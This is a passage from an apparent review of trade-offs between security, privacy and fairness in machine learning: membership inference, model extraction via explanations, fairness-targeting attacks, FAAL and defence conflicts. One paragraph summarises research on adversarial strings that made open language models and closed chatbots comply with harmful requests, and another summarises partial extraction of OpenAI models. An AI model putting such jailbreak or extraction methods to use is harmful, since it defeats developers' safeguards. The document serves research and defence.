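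The comparison subgroup has the same correct label as the smallest subgroup but belongs to the larger group. The constraint raised accuracy on the smallest subgroup's training records by 28 points but on new records by only 10. That difference is a sign of memorisation, and it helps an attacker tell training records from new ones. Adjusting the decisions after training made the attack less accurate, but it achieved equality mainly by making the model much worse for the comparison subgroup.

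On real data about law students, with race as the protected attribute, the model was least accurate on a small subgroup of the white majority. The fairness constraint raised the accuracy of membership inference against this subgroup from 71.1% to 81.8%, but raised the model's accuracy on new records from the subgroup only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Non-white students with the same label also lost some privacy, as membership inference against them became slightly more accurate, and the model's accuracy on new records from this group fell from 28.6% to 23.3%.

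The results depended on how much the model could memorise. With shallower decision trees, the attack's success rate on the white subgroup rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%, and with deeper ones it rose from 87.4% to 95.5%. In the artificial data, more training records reduced the risk. The attacker in these tests also had an unusual advantage, because Chang and Shokri used the true membership of each subgroup's records to choose the best possible cut-off for that subgroup.

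Interventions other than fairness measures can also increase memorisation. Cresswell cites an earlier test in which six common defences against adversarial examples all made membership inference more successful.

### A wider audit of fairness methods

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues found in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) that fairness methods do not always increase privacy risk. They tested five methods on six real datasets and an artificial one, using decision trees, neural networks and random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees).

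The results depended heavily on the type of model. Exponentiated gradient reduction, the constraint method that Chang and Shokri used during training, generally gave the largest reductions in risk for random forests but did poorly on decision trees and neural networks. Chang and Shokri had tested only decision trees and neural networks, so these results are compatible with theirs. Reweighting, which gives more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and label, slightly reduced the risk for these two model types. Adjusting decisions after training brought the attacks' success rate close to that of guessing but, as in the earlier experiment, greatly lowered the model's accuracy for some subgroups.

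The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed under every method used. The researchers explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model's output for its own subgroup is proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of training records in the subgroup. By this estimate, a record in a subgroup of 25 has 40 times the effect of one in a subgroup of 1,000. A fairness method can change how the model uses those 25 records, but it can't add records from people missing from the data.

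The effect of fairness training also depends on the type of attack. Cresswell notes that it can protect against standard membership inference by making the model behave more similarly across groups, but can increase the risk from attacks that treat each group separately. In Chang and Shokri's artificial data, however, both kinds of attack became more accurate on the smallest subgroup. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 60.8% for an attack with one cut-off for everyone, and from 61.8% to 69.2% for one with a separate cut-off for each subgroup.

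Differential privacy can limit the leak, but it can also reduce accuracy. Suleymanov and colleagues found that it brought attacks close to guessing in most of their tests, while accuracy for some subgroups fell below 5%. Gaps between groups often narrowed only because the model had become worse for everyone. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) also describes cases where no model can satisfy both differential privacy and exact group fairness. Roughly, changing one record can turn an exactly fair model into a slightly unfair one. A method that guarantees exact fairness must then rule that model out, which reveals something about the record. Allowing a small gap between groups avoids this particular contradiction.

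Cresswell points out that even checking for unfairness carries some risk, because developers usually have to collect sensitive details such as age, gender or race, which thieves could then steal.

### What explanations give away

When a filter blocks someone's email, the sender may reasonably ask why. Suppose the filter computes a score by adding up the weights of 10,000 words and a constant. An attacker who sees only the total score needs 10,001 well-chosen test messages to work out all the weights and the constant. If the company instead explains a decision by listing how much each word would change the score, one explanation reveals all 10,000 weights.

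In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that a similar method works on neural networks. For two-layer networks, they proved that the number of explanations an attacker needs does not grow with the number of input features. In experiments, explanations let them copy models with far fewer queries than with predictions alone. An explanation that names only the five most important words reveals less, but those may be the words a spammer most needs to change.

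Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. In 2021, Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that explanations based on a model's gradients leaked significant information about whether a record had been used in training. These explanations indicate how close a record is to the decision boundary, and training tends to move the boundary away from the records it uses.

Large language models can leak information about themselves through similar details in their output. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using an interface that gave developers information about the probabilities of possible next words. Those probabilities help honest developers see how sure a model is, but enough of them also reveal part of its structure. The final layer is only a small part of a model, so the researchers were far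 from having a complete copy.

The benefit of explanations to users is uncertain. Cresswell cites evidence that explanations of neural networks are often more faithful to the model for some groups than for others. An explanation may also fail to show that a model relies on race or gender. An attacker can collect thousands of explanations and discard the unhelpful ones, while a person whose email was blocked gets only one and can't easily check it.

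### Published models and audits

Publishing a whole model gives attackers everything they need for a white-box attack. It can also make private models easier to attack. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open language models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests, and some of the same strings worked on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company that later corrects the version on its own servers cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

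Audits create a different problem because an auditor can look a lot like an attacker. An auditor might submit many versions of the same message to find out whether a filter treats dialects differently. A spammer might do the same to find a version that gets through. A limit on queries from each account restricts both, and it may stop the auditor first. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages from one group and 3% from another. An auditor needs about 1,500 test messages, more than some black-box attacks need, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

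### What secrecy hides

The main reply to these concerns is that secrecy also hides flaws from the people who would fix them. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about them except the key. A model does not meet that standard if any outsider could find a weakness in it with a few hundred queries, whether or not its developer publishes the model.

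In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all recently accepted for publication at a leading conference. They found that seven worked mainly by making gradients hard to calculate, and they defeated six of those completely and one partly. They could do this because the details were public. If the developers had kept the defences secret, users might have gone on trusting them until an attacker found the same flaw.

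Openness has also helped researchers find unfairness. Sap et al. and Davidson et al. traced bias against African American English to public collections of labelled tweets. Outsiders testing a private filter could have measured its errors, but they would have had trouble showing that the labels partly caused them.

The comparison with cryptography is limited, however, because a company can replace a stolen key in minutes, while a flaw in a neural network is much harder to repair. Publishing a flaw immediately could therefore give attackers a long head start. To reduce this risk, Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack on language models before publishing it. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and other researchers could still study the method.

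## The case that security and fairness can be achieved together

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss under attack, but it does not require the remaining mistakes to be spread evenly. The fairness penalty that Tran and colleagues tested narrowed the gaps between groups but did not account for an attacker. Each method may therefore harm the other's goal simply because its designers left that goal out. If so, methods designed for both security and fairness could avoid much of the conflict.

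### One cause for both problems

In their 2023 workshop report, Musser and colleagues suggest that AI vulnerabilities may be more like algorithmic bias than like ordinary software flaws. A biased or vulnerable model can work exactly as its developers trained it, and may still be relying on a pattern they never meant it to use.

The same pattern can make a filter both insecure and unfair. In the earlier example, a filter recognised shops' offers by an invisible character that their software added. If only 80 of 100 honest shops use that software, the filter blocks offers from the other 20. It also lets through any spammer who copies the character. The invented figures below compare this filter with two others.

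| Evidence the filter relies on | Shops with the character whose offers arrive | Shops without it whose offers arrive | Share of spam copying the character that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invisible character | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| The wording of the offer | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Whether the recipient has bought from the sender | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 2% |

The second filter ignores the character, so it is more secure and treats the two kinds of shop more equally, but it delivers only 60 offers instead of 80. Adversarial training tends to produce this kind of filter because it discourages the use of fragile evidence without supplying anything better. The third filter uses new evidence that honest shops can provide and spammers can't easily fake, so it does better on every measure except delivery from the 80 shops that the first filter favoured.

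A shared cause would explain why some repairs help with both problems. Removing unintended patterns can reduce the conflict without ending it, however, because some unfairness has other causes. Sap and colleagues traced part of the bias against African American English to the people who labelled the tweets. In the earlier example of cats and cars, the classifier used a single robust score, but the fairest threshold still differed from the most robust one. Benz and colleagues also found large gaps between categories in a network trained mainly on robust features.

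### Attacks that target fairness

Solans, Mehrabi and their colleagues attacked fairness by poisoning the training data. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, consider an attacker who instead alters the inputs to a finished model to widen the gap between groups. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for a person, from 0 to 1, where a higher score favours that person. The attacker tries to increase

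$$L = \Big|\ \underset{x \in A}{\text{average}}\ f(x) \ -\ \underset{x \in B}{\text{average}}\ f(x)\ \Big|$$

where $A$ is the group with the higher average score and $B$ is the other group. This is a version of the demographic parity gap that uses scores instead of final decisions. To widen it, the attacker raises scores in group A and lowers them in group B.

In one example, a classifier predicted gender from photographs of faces. Without an attack, the share of positive cases it recognised differed by 3 percentage points between younger and older people. Under a small attack, the difference was 86 points. A developer who measured fairness only on unaltered photographs would have thought the classifier treated the two age groups nearly equally.

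An attack on accuracy pushes every score away from the correct answer. In half of the possible cases, an attack on fairness pushes the score in the same direction.

| Group | Correct answer | Attack on fairness | Attack on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Favourable | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| A | Unfavourable | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| B | Favourable | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
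| B | Unfavourable | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

In the second and third rows, a model that resists one attack also resists the other. To cover the remaining rows, Chai and Wang compare similar people in different groups. Take a person $a$ in group A and a person $b$ in group B, both of whom the model rightly favours. If the attacker takes $T$ small steps, then approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}}(a) \ \le\ \Delta_{\text{fair}}(b) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{n}\,\alpha K d_t$$

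Here $\Delta_{\text{acc}}(a)$ is how far an attack on accuracy moves $a$'s score, and $\Delta_{\text{fair}}(b)$ is how far an attack on fairness moves $b$'s. The number of features is $n$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $d_t$ is the distance between the two people's altered data at step $t$. The constant $K$ limits how quickly the model's sensitivity to its input can change between inputs.

Suppose there are four features and one step of 0.1, $K$ is 0.5, and an attack on fairness can move $b$'s score by 0.05. If the distance between $a$ and $b$ is 0.2, an attack on accuracy can move $a$'s score by at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. If the distance is 2, the limit is 0.25. A second result infers robust fairness from robust accuracy, and it also depends on finding similar people in the other group. Both results are therefore weak when the groups' data differ a lot. Both also give only upper limits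 on how much a score can change, so a lower limit does not prove that the actual change is smaller.

### Training for both kinds of robustness

The training method is based on a simpler inequality. The gap under attack is at most the gap without an attack plus the average change in score that the attacker causes in each group. If the original gap is 5 points and the attacker can move scores by an average of 2 points in each of the two groups, the gap can reach at most 9 points. Fairness training reduces the original gap, and adversarial training limits how far the attacker can move scores.

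Chai and Wang combine the two by training on adversarial examples with a limit $\gamma$ on unfairness:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^{\text{adv}}),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \gamma$$

Here $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is training example $i$ after an attack on accuracy. The developer can try to meet the fairness limit by changing the training labels, adding a penalty during training, or adjusting the finished model's decisions.

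The researchers tested all three versions on four datasets. The table gives the demographic parity gap for the version that adjusts decisions after training.

| Dataset and groups compared | Attack size used in training | Gap without attack | Gap under attack of 0.1 | Gap under attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, race | 0.2 | 5.0 points | 6.3 points | 8.3 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.005 | 5.0 points | 35.6 points | 84.4 points |
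| German credit, sex | 0.01 | 2.0 points | 14.0 points | 71.0 points |
| CelebA faces, age | 0.1 | 4.0 points | 13.0 points | 47.0 points |

The method worked best where training had included large attacks. On CelebA, an attack of size 0.1 left a 15-point difference between younger and older people in the share of positive cases recognised, compared with 86 points in the opening example. On COMPAS and German credit, protection soon failed as the attacks grew. Chai and Wang had already trained on the largest attacks that still allowed training to converge on each dataset, so using larger ones was not an easy remedy.

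The small overall gap on Adult Income also hides a larger gap among high earners when the network is attacked. Without an attack, the network recognised 28.2% of white high earners and 26.2% of Black high earners. Under the largest attack, these figures fell to 20.7% and 9.4%. The overall gap stayed small partly because the network gave few people of either race a favourable prediction.

Networks trained only for fairness did not stay fair under attack, but adversarial training alone helped networks stay fair. Training against attacks on fairness also made networks more accurate under attacks on accuracy. These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because adversarial training may leave a network with unequal errors on unaltered inputs and still make it harder for an attacker to increase the inequality.

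Chai and Wang point out that a completely successful attack on accuracy makes the model wrong about everyone, which brings the equalised odds gap to zero. A test of robust fairness therefore has to report accuracy as well.

### Giving more weight to the worst category

Other researchers have tried to change adversarial training to improve results for its weakest categories. Benz and colleagues made fixed adjustments to each category's weight, which lowered average accuracy considerably. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead presents FAAL, a three-step method that calculates the most demanding weights for each batch of examples.

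First, it alters the photographs in the batch to increase the loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. It then measures how badly the network does on each category. For each altered photograph, it takes the highest probability the network gives to any wrong category and subtracts the probability it gives to the right one. If the network gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3 for a photograph of a cat, the result is 0.2. A positive result means the network is wrong. The average result over a category's photographs is that category's score, $m_c$.

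The second step chooses weights $w_c$ that make the weighted total of these scores as large as possible:

$$\max_{w} \ \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\, m_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{w_c} \ \le\ \tau$$

The $C$ weights must also add up to 1. Without the limit $\tau$, the worst category would get all the weight, and the network would learn nothing about the others from that batch. With $\tau = 0$, every category gets the same weight, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. With only two categories, the weaker one would get about 65% of the weight at $\tau = 0.05$, 81% at 0.25 and 90% at 0.5.

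In the third step, the developer multiplies each example's loss by its category's weight and updates the network. The next batch gets new weights, so a category loses its extra weight once it stops being the weakest.

Zhang and colleagues used FAAL to improve networks that had already been adversarially trained. The table shows results for a large network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Some versions also use weight perturbation, which makes training harder by disturbing the network's parameters as well as its inputs. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training.

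| Network | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack | Worst category under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.1% | 52.5% | 24.4% |
| The same, after 80 passes with the remedy of Xu and colleagues | 83.3% | 47.0% | 33.1% |
| The same, after 2 passes with FAAL | 86.2% | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| The same, after 2 passes with FAAL and weight perturbation | 85.5% | 52.5% | 36.9% |
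| TRADES with weight perturbation | 85.4% | 56.2% | 25.8% |
| The same, after 2 passes with FAAL and weight perturbation | 86.8% | 53.9% | 37.0% |

FAAL alone raised the worst category's accuracy under attack by 11.3 points and lowered the average by less than 2. Since the average covers ten categories, the other nine must have lost an average of about 3 points each, or slightly more. With weight perturbation added, the average under attack did not fall, but the other nine still lost an average of more than a point each.

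Training a smaller network from scratch produced a better result. Compared with standard adversarial training, FAAL raised average accuracy under attack from 47.4% to 49.1% and the worst category's from 12.9% to 33.7%. Average accuracy without an attack fell by half a percentage point. Some of the improvement may have come from averaging the network's parameters over the later part of training, which Zhang and colleagues also did. A rival method that used such averaging reached 50.1% average accuracy under attack and 24.4% on its worst category.

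The gains were much smaller on the hundred categories of CIFAR-100. FAAL raised the worst category's accuracy under attack from 1% to 3% without changing the average of 23.6%. The 2025 method of Zhi and colleagues also improved results for weak categories but made them somewhat worse for strong ones.

FAAL equalises results across categories of object, so a developer who wanted to protect groups of people would have to weight those groups instead. That requires group labels in the training data. It also requires enough examples of each group, because extra weight on a few records can lead the network to memorise them.

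### Predicting which defences will clash

Designing one method for two goals takes expertise, so many developers would rather combine existing defences. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025) propose a method, Def\Con, for predicting, without training a model, whether two defences will conflict. The prediction takes into account whether each defence changes the data before training, acts during training, or is applied afterwards to the finished model or its outputs.

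Def\Con predicts that two defences working at the same stage will clash if the second changes the whole model or the whole dataset, because that change may undo the first. If they work at different stages, it predicts a clash only when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a company may plant a harmless backdoor in its model as a watermark, so that it can later prove a stolen copy is its own. A later defence that removes backdoors would also remove the watermark.

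The researchers checked the predictions on two image datasets, one of clothing and one of faces. Def\Con was right about seven of eight combinations that earlier studies had tested and 27 of 30 new ones. Among the new ones, it correctly predicted all 22 compatible pairs but missed three of the eight that clashed. A missed clash is the more dangerous kind of mistake for a developer who relies on Def\Con. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for compatible and clashing pairs, was 81%. Adjusting the settings of one pair removed its clash and raised the figure to 86%.

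Only six of the 30 new combinations and one of the eight earlier ones included training for group fairness. In the new tests, the researchers paired fairness training with three kinds of watermark, fingerprinting (a way to recognise stolen models), explanations, and a defence that removes backdoors by pruning parameters. Only fingerprinting conflicted with fairness training, although Def\Con had predicted that the two would be compatible. Duddu and colleagues suspect that fairness training moved the decision boundary on which the fingerprint depends.

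Pruning is the case most relevant to an attack on the model's behaviour. The test used photographs of faces and compared the model's errors for men and women when it judged whether someone was under 30.

| | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.3% | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Fairness training only | 76.9% | 10.9 points | Not reported |
| Pruning only | 65.4% | Not reported | 8.6% |
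| Both | 66.7% | 2.7 points | 20.2% |

Together, the defences reduced both the gap and the backdoor's success rate, and the model was no less accurate than with pruning alone. But it was almost 14 points less accurate than with no defence. The backdoor's success rate also varied across the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 40 points. The average and the spread are what one would expect if pruning had worked in four runs and failed completely in the fifth.

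Security defences can also conflict with each other. On the same faces, adversarial training gave a model 37.4% accuracy under attack, and pruning it afterwards reduced that to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some of the same parameters both store the backdoor and resist adversarial examples. Neither defence involved fairness, which supports the view that conflicts often come from how particular methods work.

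The tests left out the combination most relevant here, adversarial training with fairness training. Both work during training and change the whole model, so Def\Con predicts that they will clash if a developer uses them one after the other. It makes the same prediction for DP-SGD and fairness training. The researchers also did not test that pair or eight others that work during training. They note that developers can instead modify the training objective to include both goals, as Chai and Wang did.

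Compatibility also has a narrow meaning in these tests. Fairness training and explanations count as compatible if the model stays fair and the explanations stay faithful to it, even if an attacker could use those explanations. Duddu and colleagues judge a pair of defences without considering how much accuracy the model loses compared with an undefended one. They leave developers to decide how to compare a loss in one defence with a loss in another.

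They then tested six combinations of three defences each and report that all six worked. Three of the combinations included fairness training. However, they had built the combinations from pairs that already worked, so the results do not show how often three defences chosen at random would work together. Developers can check their own models with Amulet, a Python library that Asim Waheed and colleagues released in September 2025 for measuring how a defence against one risk affects other risks.

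### When a smaller cost is still a trade-off

One objection to this research is that lowering average performance to narrow a gap is a trade-off, however small the loss. Zhang and colleagues accept that average robustness and worst-category robustness conflict. Their method reduces how much average robustness is lost in improving the worst category, but critics can reasonably say that a smaller loss does not show the goals to be compatible.

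Whether security and fairness can improve together depends partly on the starting network. A developer with the standard network in the CIFAR-10 table could make its worst category much more robust without lowering average accuracy under attack. A developer who already had the TRADES network with weight perturbation, which had the highest average under attack, would have to accept an average 2.3 points lower to improve the worst category. Both goals can therefore improve together until a network is close to the Pareto front, where improving one must worsen the other. These experiments cannot show where that front lies, because a better training method might still improve on every network in the table.

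The second developer's decision to accept the loss should depend on which mistakes matter most. If an attacker altered 100 photographs from each of the ten categories, FAAL would prevent about 11 mistakes in the worst category and cause about 34 more in the other nine. That reduces total harm only if a mistake in the worst category is more than about three times as harmful as one elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driving system that recognises inanimate objects reliably under attack but often fails to recognise people. The exchange could easily be worthwhile for that system, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

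## What divides the views, and the evidence on each point

Researchers who think security and fairness are compatible expect methods better than FAAL to keep reducing the loss in average robustness, while those who think the goals conflict expect some loss to remain with any method. The two sides also disagree about whether results on photographs of animals apply to people, whether attacks are common enough to justify the drawbacks of defending against them, and who should decide which losses to accept.

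### Is the conflict in the data or in the method?

Counting published conflicts doesn't show whether security measures and fairness generally conflict. For every pair of five properties, Cresswell found examples of each property harming the other, but deliberately left out cases where one helps the other.

It is more useful to compare many designs at once. Suppose a company has tried four spam filters, with these invented results.

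| Filter | Attacks blocked | Gap between regions in legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5 points |
| B | 75% | 12 points |
| C | 80% | 4 points |
| D | 85% | 9 points |

C is more secure and fairer than both A and B. A developer who had tried only A and B would conclude that improving security reduces fairness, but switching to C would improve both. Choosing between C and D involves a real trade-off because each is better on one measure, so they form the Pareto front of these four filters. A fifth filter might still beat both.

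Vassilev and colleagues call a design inefficient if it lies behind the Pareto front, meaning that another design is better on at least one property and no worse on the rest. They recommend testing a new defence on several properties together and plotting the results, though they acknowledge that this takes more resources and often produces no clear winner. Many experiments on adversarial training compared one defended network with one undefended network, and a trade-off between the two does not show that either was on the front.

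Experiments can't prove that no better design exists, but *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves a limit that applies to every training method. In its setting, an attacker gains control of each training record with probability $\alpha$. The attacker knows the other records and the training method, and can replace the controlled records with anything. The developer sees only the resulting dataset and wants a classifier with a low error rate and a small demographic parity gap.

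Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population and $P_1$ the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert construct cases where, with a probability of at least one half, the developer ends up with a classifier that is worse than another available one by at least these amounts:

$$\text{extra error} \ \ge\ \min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\ 2P_0P_1\Big\}$$

$$\text{extra gap} \ \ge\ \min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\Big\}$$

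The table applies these formulas to an attacker who controls 1% of the records.

| Smaller group's share | Extra error | Extra gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 2% | 1 point | 26 points |
| 1% | 1 point | 51 points |
| 0.5% | 1 point | 100 points |

Small groups suffer most because the attacker can aim every corrupted record at them. In a dataset of 10,000 records, the attacker controls about 100. That is only 2% of the size of a group of 5,000, but as many records as a group of 100 has in total.

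A spam-filtering example illustrates the proof. Mail comes from two regions, A and B, with 10% from B. Almost all mail from A is legitimate, almost all mail from B is spam, and the developer has two filters that both handle this mail correctly. One filter delivers a rare kind of message, X, and blocks another rare kind, Y, while the other filter does the opposite. Either X is legitimate mail from B and Y is spam from A, or the reverse.

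The attacker plants fake records of X and Y with the regions and labels swapped. Among 10,000 records, the developer sees about 50 real and 50 fake examples of each kind and cannot tell which are real. More data would not help, because the number of fakes would grow in proportion. If the developer chooses the wrong filter, it blocks all mail from B and delivers all mail from A.

In a second construction, the attacker leaves the developer with a classifier that is as accurate as any available but unnecessarily unfair, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. With 1% corruption and a group that makes up 10% of the population, the attack adds at least 5 points to the fairness gap.

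These limits apply to sets of classifiers that Konstantinov and Lampert built for the purpose. In the spam example, even the right filter delivers only about 5% of B's mail and 99% of A's, which is far from typical. In the first construction, the attacker damages accuracy and fairness together, so it doesn't show that pursuing one harms the other. The formula is still useful to developers because it shows that the possible damage depends mainly on the corruption rate divided by the small group's share. Careful checks on where records come from therefore matter most when a group is small.

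The later paper *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) also finds that smaller groups are more vulnerable to corrupted data, but it shows that the choice of method matters too. A classifier allowed to make some decisions at random can satisfy demographic parity while losing accuracy only in proportion to the corruption rate.

Duddu and colleagues, in their 2023 survey, look for causes in both the data and the training. They conjecture that unintended effects of defences arise from overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data, and from memorisation of individual records. They measure how far a model has memorised record $i$ by training it with and without that record:

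$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

If models classify a record correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 40% of the time when not, the difference is 0.55. A difference near zero means models do about as well on the record when trained only on other records.

The survey then lists factors linked to overfitting and memorisation, and records how each defence changes them and how those changes affect each risk. A defence is likely to conflict with a risk when it changes a factor in a way that increases that risk.

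| Defence | Effect on the model | Risk that this effect increases |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Behaves more differently on training records than on new ones | Membership inference |
| Training for group fairness | Has a decision boundary closer to most training records | Evasion |
| Differential privacy | Has a decision boundary closer to training records | Evasion |

The factors sometimes have opposite effects on the same risk. Adversarial training also moves the decision boundary away from most training records, which by itself should make membership inference harder, but experiments have found that the attack becomes easier. A developer therefore can't work out the overall effect by adding up the arrows in the survey's tables and still has to test the model.

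One factor is the length of the data's tail, which is longer when more categories have few records. Duddu and colleagues associate a longer tail with a higher risk of evasion, poisoning, membership inference and unfair treatment. If that association is causal, collecting more records from rare categories could reduce all four risks. Another factor is the model's capacity, or number of parameters, which the developer can change without new data.

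Memorisation can't explain every conflict. The classifier in the earlier cats-and-cars example set only a threshold, so it could not memorise anything. Its conflict came from the unequal spread of the two categories, which a better way of choosing the threshold could not reduce, though a better score could.

To test whether the method or the data is the main obstacle, researchers could try many methods on the same data and plot the best results, then repeat the test after adding records from the smaller groups or new kinds of evidence about everyone. If new methods kept improving both security and fairness on the original data, the method was the main obstacle. If results improved only after the data changed, the obstacle was probably the data. FAAL's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the method explains at least part of the gap, because FAAL greatly improved results for the worst category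 with the same photographs.

### Do results on cats and cars apply to people?

A gap in error rates between categories can become a gap between groups of people if some groups submit more of the difficult inputs. Suppose an insurer's model sorts photographs of damage into a hard category and an easy one, with the same standard errors that Xu and colleagues measured on cats and cars. Suppose also that 80% of photographs from rural customers are in the hard category, compared with 20% of those from urban customers.

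| | Error for rural customers | Error for urban customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.7 points |
| Adversarial training | 29.1% | 11.8% | 17.2 points |

If the error depends only on the category, the gap between the groups is

$$|s_A - s_B| \times |e_1 - e_2|$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of each group's inputs in the hard category, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two categories. If both groups submitted the same mixture, the gap between them would be zero, however badly the model did on hard photographs. A developer can therefore estimate part of the effect on people from two things that are fairly easy to measure, the errors by category and the mixture each group submits.

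That estimate misses differences within a category. A model may be easier to fool about one person than another, even when both submit the same kind of photograph. Vedant Nanda and colleagues studied this in 2020 using two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace, along with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared groups by how far their images lay from a network's decision boundary, and proposed two ways to estimate that distance.

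In almost all cases, they found some subgroup that was less robust than the others, sometimes one defined by race or gender. They attributed the differences to both the data distribution and the complicated boundaries that deep networks learn. Their work is more relevant to people than a comparison of cats and cars, and it gives another reason to measure fairness under attack as well as on unaltered inputs.

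However, to show that a defence makes inequality worse, and not just that robustness is unequal, researchers have to compare networks with and without the defence on data that include group labels. Later tests of this kind have had mixed results. Adversarial training helped Chai and Wang's networks stay fair under attack, and robust training improved some fairness measures in *Fast & Fair*, but outlier removal lowered accuracy on the worst-served group in Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' tests on face photographs.

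The evidence on people supports the claims that groups can differ in robustness and that removing outliers can harm rare groups. It gives less support to the claim that adversarial training generally widens gaps between demographic groups. That claim still depends heavily on results for object categories.

A convincing test would train the same network with and without adversarial training on data about people, and report standard and robust error for each group within each category. It would also need enough people from small groups, because with 100 test images from a group and a true error of 10%, chance can move the measured error by about 6 points in either direction. With 2,000 images, the margin is about 1.3 points.

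### Is the threat real enough to justify the cost?

A defence that makes a model less accurate may do more harm than the attacks it prevents. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that this is true for many companies, and that those companies should change the system around the model instead.

They compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and $r$ the cost of a mistake caused by an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that altered inputs give the robust model no extra trouble. The robust model then reduces total harm if

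$$r\,p\,(A - z) \ >\ (1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on altered inputs, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes on unaltered inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the condition simplifies to $z < pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, even before counting the cost of training it.

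The result is very sensitive to how much harm an attack does.

| Cost of an attacker's success, compared with an ordinary mistake | Largest accuracy loss worth accepting |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points |
| 10 times as high | 8.7 points |
| 100 times as high | 47.7 points |

Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model wrongly approves. An ordinary customer might repay the money, or a court might recover some of it, but a criminal may already have moved it abroad. A bank could therefore have good reason to accept a loss of accuracy that would make no sense for a shop's product recommendations.

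The formula understates how often robust models fail under attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, adversarial training raised average error from about 7% to 15.5%. If all errors count equally, the formula implies that this is worthwhile once attackers alter about 9% of inputs. But the adversarially trained network got 56.4% of photographs wrong under attack, and using that figure raises the break-even point to about 16%.

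It also uses a single average for everyone, which can hide a loss to a small group. In the invented example below, 1% of inputs are attacks, both groups start with 95% accuracy, and every mistake is weighted equally.

| | Larger group (90% of users) | Smaller group (10% of users) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to the defence | 0.5 points | 4 points | 0.85 points |
| Accuracy gained by resisting attacks, before that loss | 0.95 points | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |
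| **Net change** | **+0.45 points** | **−3.05 points** | **+0.10 points** |

The company would make slightly fewer mistakes overall, but the smaller group would suffer about three more per 100 decisions. A fairer calculation would find the break-even point separately for each group.

Raff and colleagues recommend several measures that leave the model unchanged or alter it in other ways. The table lists some of them, with a last column inferred from how each measure works.

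| Measure | Purpose | Likely effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign each training record and its label cryptographically, so that later changes are detectable | Preventing poisoning | Little harm, because the check ignores how unusual a record is |
| Require a credit card or access key | Making evasion more costly | May exclude people who cannot get one |
| Retrain the model regularly | Making successful attacks expire | Depends on the new data |
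| Check a random sample of the model's answers by hand | Estimating how often attacks occur | Can reveal unfair errors if the sample includes enough people from each group |
| Combine rare categories into "other" | Making differential privacy easier | May hide differences that matter to small groups |

Moving the defence outside the model can avoid the conflict with fairness or move it to another part of the system. Signing records, for example, avoids the conflict because, unlike outlier removal, it does not penalise unusual records.

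The survey also examined eight reported attacks. In one, researchers copied part of a commercial spam filter and evaded both the copy and the original, but other parts of the email security system still worked. In another, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, or in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key, would protect better than a more robust face model. Such a requirement would be harder on some users than on others, as would requiring office visits from people whom a face check rejects.

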